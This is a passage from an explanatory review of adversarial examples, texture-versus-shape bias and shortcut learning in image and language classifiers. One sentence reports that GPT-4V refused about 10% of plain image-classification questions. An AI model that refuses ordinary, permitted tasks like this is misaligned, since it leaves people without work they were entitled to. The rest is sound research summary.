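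Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never denied that adversarial examples can be bugs. They had argued that fixing the bugs will not be enough, because attackers can still make useful features point to the wrong class. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's results support their account of transfer, because models trained on the adversarial examples that did not transfer failed to learn to classify ordinary images.

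Nakkiran's results complicate one of their stronger conclusions, that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. After training on standard examples, his network followed the visible rule more often (40.4%) than it answered correctly (23.7%). When he limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, it followed the visible rule less often (27.3%) than it answered correctly (33.2%). The network learned something from the non-robust features in both cases, but whether it relied on them more than on visible ones depended on how he built the attack.

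Nakkiran also designed a task in which the data should contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule for telling the two apart would withstand pixel changes of up to 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones. Changing the pixels by 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the training data, so the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept this as a clear demonstration of a bug, and add that networks do not become vulnerable on this task without label noise or overfitting.

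Nakkiran's most basic objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can invent another that has the same value on every naturally occurring image but a different value on slightly altered images. The invented feature is just as useful but not robust, so under this definition every dataset has non-robust features. Goh found a related problem. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust part.

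Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition does not fully capture the intuitive idea, but they argue that their experiments exclude mixtures of this kind. If the features were such mixtures, an attack would reverse only the useless part. A network trained on the fixed-label images would then connect the useful part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs. This answers Goh well but Nakkiran less completely, because it replaces the definition with a practical test of whether a second network can learn something from the altered images that works on unaltered ones. The result could depend on the choice of networks.

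### How many attacks are bugs?

Both kinds of adversarial example exist. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common each is by attacking one network and showing the altered images to four others, trained in the same way from different random starts. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved, as a fraction of the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks also respond as if the class had really changed, while a value near 0 means that the attack exploited a flaw specific to the first network.

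When attacks could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 1 level out of 255, 64.3% of the successful ones scored below 0.10. That share fell to 39.6% at 3 levels, 14.5% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. Blind spots therefore explain many of the smallest successful attacks, while stronger attacks mostly reverse features that the networks share.

The two kinds of attack also responded differently to small image edits and to training methods. When the researchers slightly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the altered images, standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, but about 86% of Nakkiran-style examples went back to the correct label. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for network parameters that can shift slightly without raising the loss much. It cut the share of low-scoring attacks at one level from 64.3% to 27.8%, but did not increase the size of change needed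 to reverse the shared features. Adversarial training made that change about four times as large and also protected against blind spots. This is evidence that adversarial examples have at least two causes, only one of which resembles learning from grass.

Crawford and colleagues also offer an explanation for the weak robustness that Li and colleagues found in networks trained on a robust dataset. In their replication, such a network was 2.0% accurate under attacks of 8 levels, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network used as the filter. Most successful attacks reversed shared features rather than exploiting blind spots. On their account, the new network learned non-robust features again because the images still contained them. If so, the gap suggests that the filter is imperfect and doesn't show that a network with only robust features would be vulnerable.

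### Features that help only one kind of training

Li and colleagues raised another objection, about what "useful" should mean. All the experiments so far used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images. Other methods learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise. Li and colleagues argue that if non-robust features describe something real about the images, they should be useful under these methods too.

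They built robust and non-robust datasets with the filtering procedure of Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks on each dataset with all four methods. They added a simple classifier on top of each network and measured its accuracy as a fraction of what the same method achieved with the original images. The lowest of the four fractions was the overall score. On CIFAR-10, this score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Under supervised learning alone, the two kinds of feature had seemed about equally useful.

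Likewise, adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features.

This conclusion depends on a demanding standard for what counts as real. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it encode a faint pattern, however well the pattern predicts the label, because getting the pattern wrong barely affects the reconstruction. In the earlier example, cue B would score badly on such a test although it identifies the label perfectly. The result counts against treating non-robust features as general-purpose descriptions of what is in a picture, and it suggests that networks share them partly because they share a training objective.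 It does not refute the claim that these features predict labels in ordinary photographs. Whether to call a pattern real if it predicts labels but does little else is partly a philosophical question.

### Too many features for the available space

A more recent explanation is that the problem comes from how networks store features. A layer of a network represents an image as a list of n numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the n-dimensional space of such lists. At most n directions can all be at right angles to one another. A network can represent more than n features by using directions that are almost at right angles, which researchers call superposition.

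Overlapping features interfere. When a later layer reads off feature j, it receives

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ),

where aⱼ is the strength of feature j itself, the sum runs over all the other features i, and vᵢ · vⱼ measures the overlap between two directions. Most features are inactive on any ordinary image, so the sum is usually small. An attacker can make it large by activating many unrelated features slightly. For example, if 100 features each overlap with the "dog" feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 apiece but 0.5 in total. The altered image could then set off the "dog" feature without containing anything that predicts dogs in ordinary photographs.

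Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks packed in more features and, apart from one dip, became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features.

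The researchers could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct ResNet18's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. But the researchers had no way to reduce superposition in ResNet18, so they could not test whether doing so would make it more robust.

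*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested the mechanism more precisely with an artificial task. Each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct answer after an attack and confirm that it had not changed. They used networks with fewer internal numbers than classes, which forces the classes to overlap, and derived a formula for the most damaging change. The changes found by a standard attack had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those the formula predicted, where 1 is a perfect match. In networks with as many internal numbers as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

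Their experiments suggest that attacks may also transfer because networks arrange the classes in similar ways. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. This complicates the estimates by Crawford and colleagues, who treat an attack that affects several networks as one that reverses a predictive feature of the data. The networks could instead share a vulnerability because they have the same pattern of interference.

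The relabelling experiments are harder to explain this way, since interference alone gives no obvious reason why a new network should learn to classify ordinary photographs. Gorton and Lewis propose that the alterations encode combinations of features that are useful in themselves, and that the new network learns from those, but they did not test this. If they are right, the altered images contain real information about the label, and the fragility comes from how the network stores it. Stevinson and colleagues similarly say that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

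The evidence from realistic image classifiers is still limited. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, and that the results for deep networks are correlations.

Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured how well interference between the classes predicted the side effects of an attack. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the final representation to two numbers, but only 0.16 when they allowed ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with ten. The analysis covers only the final layer, so superposition in earlier layers may account for more of the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, so predictive non-robust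 patterns could also contribute in the same networks.

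## Do networks really prefer texture to shape?

People can see texture, unlike the patterns that adversarial attacks reverse, so researchers can directly test how much a network depends on it. They do this by making pictures with the texture of one class and the shape of another. Geirhos and Michaelis used such pictures to argue that standard networks strongly prefer texture. More recent experiments, which remove one cue instead of putting the two in conflict, seem to contradict this.

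### Making and scoring a cue-conflict image

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one class with the texture of another. Geirhos and Michaelis started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread evenly over 16 categories such as "cat", "bottle" and "truck". For animals, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. A bottle has no comparable surface pattern, so they used a photograph of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly.

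They merged the pictures by a technique called style transfer, which uses the internal responses of a trained network. Let Fᵢ(p) be the response of filter i at position p in the image. The responses at every position record what is where, and style transfer treats them as the picture's content. To capture its style, the technique computes

Gᵢⱼ = Σ Fᵢ(p) · Fⱼ(p),

where the sum runs over all positions p. This number is large if filters i and j tend to respond strongly in the same places, but the sum discards the places themselves. The procedure then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its content is close to the cat's and its values of G are close to those of the elephant skin.

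The result was 1,280 images. In 80 of them the shape and the texture came from the same category, so the analysis left those out. The score for the rest is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture in an image. For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. It gave the shape label for 11.7% of the images and the texture label for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither and were left out of the calculation.

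In the original experiment, ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. When people's choices matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2%, 31.2% and 42.9% for three other networks.

Geirhos and Michaelis had also tried the simpler approach of removing texture, by showing silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse on these than people did. But networks often fail on images that look unlike their training photographs, so the failures might have had little to do with texture. Style transfer produces images whose statistics are closer to those of photographs.

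### Small patches and painted photographs

A network might rely on texture because local detail is enough to classify most ImageNet images. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge investigated this with BagNets, which resemble ResNet-50 but classify an image only by pooling evidence from small patches of it. A BagNet with small patches therefore cannot use the position of an animal's ears relative to its paws.

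Geirhos and Michaelis report that a BagNet with patches of 9 by 9 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, ranked the correct ImageNet label among its top five, out of 1,000 possible labels, for 70.0% of images. This top-5 accuracy was 86.4% with patches 33 pixels wide and 92.9% for an unrestricted ResNet-50. Local cues therefore nearly suffice for ImageNet, although this does not establish that ResNet-50 depends on the same cues as a BagNet.

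They then built Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which texture carries no information about the label. They repainted every photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434 and kept the original label. Most of each object's outline survives the repainting. After training on these images, the 9-pixel BagNet had a top-5 accuracy of 10.0% on them, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

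This training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so its design does not force it to classify by texture. The researchers suggest that ordinary training leads to a shortcut: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN [convolutional neural network] learn much else?" After the new training, the network's first answer was right for 60.18% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.13% after ordinary training.

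### Where the bias comes from

Hermann and colleagues asked whether shape is inherently harder for these networks to learn. They trained networks to name either the shape or the texture in images where the two conflict. Their cleanest test used Navon figures, in which copies of a small letter form a different large letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale. ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. AlexNet also needed less data and less training to learn the large letter than the small one.

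The researchers therefore looked for the cause in how engineers train networks on ImageNet. Standard training shows the network a random crop of each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture. A crop that small may contain plenty of an animal's fur but not its outline. Engineers can also augment the data in other ways, such as by blurring the images. The table gives the shape bias of networks based on ResNet-50. The baselines vary slightly because the researchers trained a separate one for each kind of comparison.

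| Change to training or design | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|
| Central crops instead of random ones | 19.5% | 28.4% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 19.5% | 36.1% |
| The same, with larger crops, more frequent alterations and longer training | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Learning to detect how far an image has been rotated, instead of learning labels | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Contrastive learning instead of learning labels | 21.9% | 37.0% |
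| Learning labels, with the alterations used in contrastive learning | 21.9% | 40.4% |
| Attention instead of convolution | 23.2% | 20.2% |

Augmentation had the largest effect. The training objective seemed to matter too, but the contrastive result alone is misleading because contrastive learning also alters the images. A network trained on labels with the same alterations had an even higher shape bias. Architecture had a small effect. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets the network weigh nearby positions by their content, barely changed the score. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

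As with Stylized-ImageNet, the move towards shape reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. The network with a shape bias of 62.2% classified 71.1% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 76.6% for the baseline. This drop is to be expected if texture carries real information about ImageNet labels. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) found in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* that a more shape-biased network was 26.5 percentage points less accurate on dog breeds.

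A network with a low shape bias can still represent shape. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of ordinary ImageNet networks as they processed cue-conflict images. Using ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the texture in 80.9% of images and the shape in 66.2%, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, shape was easier to identify than texture, at 77.9% against 65.6%. Information about shape declined after the convolutional layers, so part of the bias arises as the network turns its internal representation into an answer.

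### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test produced much of the apparent bias, and they identify three faults in the test's design.

First, style transfer gives these images colour and pieces of outline from the texture source as well as its texture. If the source is a crowd of chairs, for instance, the image may still contain recognisable bits of chair.

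They also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. Convolutional networks pool evidence across positions, which gives the texture an advantage. In a control experiment that supports this objection, Geirhos and Michaelis cut textures to fit an object's silhouette and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias weakened. They considered those images harder to interpret because texture and shape are less clearly separated in them.

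The last fault is that the human participants clicked on icons that were silhouettes of the 16 objects, which may have encouraged them to match shapes when they were unsure.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found another reason to doubt the human score. They asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in images from two test sets, including the original cue-conflict set. For the cue-conflict images, agreement between people was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the textures were evidently hard to identify, so people may sometimes have chosen the shape because it was all they recognised.

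Kim and colleagues also criticise the scoring. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that scores 80% and 20%, although the second is far better at recognising both. When they stored the numbers inside ResNets with less and less precision, the networks' measured shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose, but separate tests of each cue showed that the networks were getting worse at recognising both.

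The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third, but the test accepts only "cat" or "dog". The test then records "cat". With all ImageNet labels allowed, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With restricted labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. By the usual formula, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with restricted labels, both of which indicate a preference for texture.

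### Removing one cue at a time

Instead of making cues conflict, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy survived. They chose 50 images from each of the same 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
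- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
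|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (a transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT (a transformer) | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin (a transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
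| CLIP (a transformer trained on captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 88.0% depended more on local shape than on texture. Classes that depended unusually little on local shape included "zebra", "spider's web" and "stone wall".

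People's accuracy also fell most when local shape was disrupted, and hardly fell when texture was reduced. Because they chose from written names, the icons cannot be the only reason people appear to depend on shape.

Modern training raised the share of performance that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was removed from 28% to 62%, with no change to its architecture. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that training matters more than architecture. But training does not explain everything, because some other convolutional networks with elaborate training kept only 22% to 24%. Modern training also often includes erasing or mixing parts of images, which may have prepared the networks for shuffled image pieces in particular.

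The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on five datasets from each of three fields. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape hurt performance the most. Networks for medical images depended more on colour, except on chest images, which are grey. Reducing texture hurt performance moderately on images of tissue and blood cells, and little on images of skin and retinas. Networks for satellite and aerial images depended on texture the most, probably because repeating patterns, more than outlines, distinguish classes such as fields and residential areas. The same architecture relied on different cues depending on what predicted the label in its training data, as expected if networks use whatever signal is available.

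Shuffling adds visible grid lines, which weakens the comparison between shape and texture. As a control, the researchers drew the lines from an 8-by-8 shuffle over unshuffled pictures. ResNet-50 with basic training kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 6.9% with real shuffling. The lines alone reduced accuracy about half as much as the full shuffle, although they also interrupt some contours. For ConvNeXtV2 the figures were 91.1% and 34.7%, so the lines mattered much less.

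The other problem is that the alterations are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information in an image and all of the texture, while the smoothing filter left 80% of the shape and 52% of the texture. A network that kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing may have been using the texture that remained. The researchers acknowledge that their alterations reduce a cue without eliminating it.

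### Can both sets of results stand?

The cue-conflict test measures preference, which is the cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while suppression measures reliance, which is how much accuracy the network loses on ordinary images when one cue is removed. If both cues identify the object equally well, a network could follow texture in every conflict and still lose no accuracy when texture is removed, because shape would be enough.

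This only partly reconciles the results, since ResNet-50 seems to favour texture in one test and depend more on shape in the other. A simple calculation suggests how both could be true. Suppose a network adds up the evidence from shape and texture, and needs a total of at least 14 to recognise an object in a photograph. In a cue-conflict image, it follows the stronger cue. Spreading the texture over the background multiplies the texture evidence by 1.5, and smoothing and shuffling reduce the evidence by the percentages above.

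| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from shape in a photograph | 10 | 12 |
| Evidence from texture in a photograph | 12 | 10 |
| Cue-conflict image | Texture wins, 18 to 10 | Texture wins, 15 to 12 |
| Photograph after smoothing | 14.2, correct | 14.8, correct |
| Photograph after shuffling | 13.8, wrong | 12.2, wrong |

Both networks would look texture-biased in the first test and shape-dependent in the second, even though A gives more weight to texture in ordinary photographs and B gives more to shape. The numbers are invented, and real networks do not simply add two cues together, but the example illustrates that the two sets of results are compatible. It also illustrates that they do not show which cue ResNet-50 relies on more in everyday use.

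The disagreement is also partly about what "texture" means. Geirhos and Michaelis count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues define texture more narrowly, as repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and treat the form of an object's parts as local shape. Some of what the cue-conflict test records as texture would be local shape by this definition.

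Comparisons between networks and people are more reliable, because both saw the same altered images. ResNet-50 with basic training lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost 2%. It also lost far more than people did when local shape was disrupted. So it depends more than people do on fine and local detail, whether that detail is called texture or shape.

However, ResNet-50 does not seem to pool evidence from small patches as a BagNet does. The pieces in a 6-by-6 shuffle are about 37 pixels wide, so roughly three-fifths of the possible 9-pixel patches would stay intact. A network that relied on such patches should lose less accuracy than ResNet-50 did, although the grid lines account for some of ResNet-50's loss.

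Kim and colleagues instead used separate pictures for each cue. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as "hourglass", and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as "brain coral". For each picture they recorded the rank r of the correct answer among the network's possible answers. They defined sensitivity to a cue as the average of 1/r, so a picture scores 1 if the correct answer is ranked first and 1/2 if it is ranked second. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

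ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The network therefore recognised each cue alone about equally well. But this test never puts the cues in conflict, and the two sets of pictures come from different classes, so the result does not refute the finding that texture has more influence when both cues are present.

There is some evidence that texture matters in unaltered photographs too. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, gave a network pictures of 56 kinds of texture and recorded which objects it named. They then assigned each ordinary ImageNet photograph the texture whose pictures had produced the most similar answers. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the texture typical of their class and photographs with other textures.

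Some of this difference comes from the method, because an error makes a mismatched texture more likely. If a network mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, its outputs will resemble those for honeycomb-like textures, and the method will probably assign one of those textures to the photograph. As a check, the researchers asked ten students to choose which of four textures best matched each photograph in a sample. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the assigned textures partly match what people see.

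### Newer networks and the effect of prompts

Most of the debate concerns convolutional networks, but many newer classifiers are vision transformers. These divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information from all of them, however far apart. In the suppression experiment, the basic transformer, ViT, had almost the same results as a ResNet-50 with modern training, although combining distant patches might be expected to favour shape. Kim and colleagues found that Swin, a transformer that builds up from small regions to larger ones, was more sensitive to shape than ViT.

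Training with language seems to help more consistently. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions, came closest to people in the suppression experiment. Kim and colleagues found a significant preference for shape in every version of CLIP they tested, and in DINOv2, a family of models that learns from images without captions. Language guidance need not involve captions on CLIP's scale. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding it to ordinary classifier training shifted networks from texture towards shape on a smaller cue-conflict set.

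Changing the images can have a similar effect. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training that imitates the development of human vision. The resulting networks had a higher shape bias than an adversarially trained one. They also grouped test pictures by the abstract shape in them, while an ordinary network grouped the same pictures mainly by the surrounding scene.

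Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, usually combine an image network such as CLIP with a language model. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave 19 of these models the original cue-conflict images and asked which of the 16 categories best described each one. Eighteen had a shape bias between 52.9% and 73.8%. The other, OpenAI's GPT-4V, had a shape bias of 47.9% and refused to answer about 10% of the questions. So most of the models favoured shape, but much less than people did. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

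Much of this preference comes from the image network. CLIP alone had a shape bias of about 60%, and connecting an image network to a language model changed that network's shape bias by between −9.5 and +7.4 percentage points. One model that the researchers examined closely usually put nearly all its confidence in one cue. Shape and texture were its top two answers in only 17.7% of cases.

Gavrikov and colleagues then tested whether a prompt could change the preference. Asking a model to "identify the primary texture in the image" lowered its shape bias, while asking for the primary shape often made little difference, which suggests that the models were already using shape by default. They also had a language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the resulting scores as feedback. The best prompts moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, as low as 49% and as high as 72% with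 little effect on accuracy. This shows that steering is possible, but the figures may overstate how well the prompts would work on other images, because the researchers searched for prompts on the same images they used to measure the result.

Instructions have a limited effect on people as well. When Geirhos and Michaelis told participants to ignore the shape and click on the texture, the participants' shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%. The prompts did not retrain the vision-language models, so the models must already have had information about both shape and texture, as did the older networks that Hermann and colleagues examined. A prompt can change which cue determines a model's answer, but in these experiments it never made a model choose shape as consistently as people do.

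## How far do models rely on backgrounds, hospital marks and cue words?

Texture is part of the object, but many other cues lie outside it, and people can usually see them once pointed out. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers documented such cues in photographs, X-rays and text. Geirhos and colleagues later presented several of these cases as one pattern, but the original experiments differ in how much they establish.

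### From three cows to controlled swaps

Beery and colleagues printed only three photographs to show the contrast between cows in a pasture and cows on a beach, along with the labels that a commercial recognition service gave them. Cows in separate photographs can differ in size, pose and lighting, so the comparison does not establish that the grass caused the difference in labels.

They measured error rates on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites in the American Southwest had an error rate of 19.06% at the same sites on other days and 41.04% at nine new sites. When they cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Errors still more than doubled at new sites, so backgrounds were probably only part of the problem, although the crops kept some background. Lighting and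 camera type also varied between sites.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much models rely on backgrounds by using a program to cut out objects and paste them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Their test set, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle". Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which might themselves lower accuracy. The researchers therefore compared accuracy on backgrounds from the object's own class with accuracy on backgrounds from a random class. Both sets contain these artefacts, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a misleading background.

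| Test images | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| New background, same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| New background, random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

The misleading background lowered the ImageNet-trained network's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points. Without the same-class control, the drop would have appeared to be 19.9 points. Across several architectures, the drop was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why ImageNet training reduced the drop. Using finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, and using more images made no noticeable difference.

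They also estimated that networks trained on the nine classes need the background to classify about 35% of the images. They counted an image if the network classified the original correctly but misclassified it when the background was replaced with one from a random class. This estimate lacks the same-class control, so it probably includes some failures caused by pasting.

As networks became more accurate, they got better at guessing the class from the background alone, but wrong backgrounds also misled them less.

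### Waterbirds on land

In ImageNet-9, the link between object and background comes from the photographs themselves. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created such a link artificially in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, to test training methods that use labels for both the bird and the background. They made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of forest or open water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

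The test set splits each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, so accuracy can be measured separately for each of the four combinations. A ResNet-50 with standard training was right 97.3% of the time on average but only 60.0% on its worst combination. The average is high despite this failure because it weights the combinations by how common they are in the training data.

The network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. It could have memorised the exceptions while using the background for everything else. The result also depends heavily on the length of training. After one pass through the training images, average accuracy was 93.8% and accuracy on the worst combination was 6.7%. The 60.0% figure therefore describes one training recipe and is not a general measure of how much ResNet-50 relies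 on backgrounds. On both Waterbirds and ImageNet-9, Moayeri and colleagues found that models relied more on backgrounds after adversarial training.

### The hospital behind the X-ray

A cue can also come from the way an institution makes its images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays.

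They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from a third institution, in Indiana.

A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If each pneumonia X-ray is paired with each X-ray without pneumonia, the rule therefore orders about 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the pairs correctly. Another 25% are ties because both X-rays come from the same hospital. Ties count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

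Geirhos and colleagues write that the pneumonia model had learned to identify hospitals. In the original study, a separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the two main institutions. This shows that the X-rays contain enough information to identify the hospital, but not that the pneumonia model used it.

The evidence that the pneumonia network relied on the hospital is indirect but strong. Within a single institution, where identifying the hospital couldn't help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Zech and colleagues also built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. They kept the pneumonia rate at 5% in every set but varied how the cases were split between the institutions.

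| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two institutions | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the institutions it was trained on, but it did no better in Indiana. It is less certain whether the shortcut made the network worse in Indiana, because the data from there contained only 39 pneumonia cases. The original network, trained on all the data from both institutions, did at least as well there as networks trained on either one alone. The clearest harm was that the score of 0.931 greatly overstated how well the network could recognise pneumonia.

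### Words that give away the answer

Language models can find similar cues in the way people write test questions. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason and picks the statement that connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The reason supports the claim if other search engines don't redirect to Google, but not if they all do.

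BERT, a language model from 2018, was tested on choosing which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. It scored 77% in the best of 20 training runs, close to the 79.8% average for people without training in the task. But it scored up to 71% when it saw only the two statements, which aren't enough to solve the task properly without the claim and the reason.

The strongest single cue was the word "not". In 64% of the examples, it appeared in only one of the two statements, and that statement was the right answer 61% of the time. In the test set, it was right only 52% of the time, so always picking the statement with "not", and guessing when neither or both had it, would score only about 52%. BERT must have combined many cues, and Niven and Kao found others in common words such as "is" and "do" and in pairs such as "will not". BERT also relied on "not" less than simpler models did.

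To cancel these cues, they added a copy of each example with the claim negated, which made the other statement correct. Every word then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its median to about 50%, the same as guessing. They concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. But the original training set had only 1,210 examples, so BERT might have learned the task from more data.

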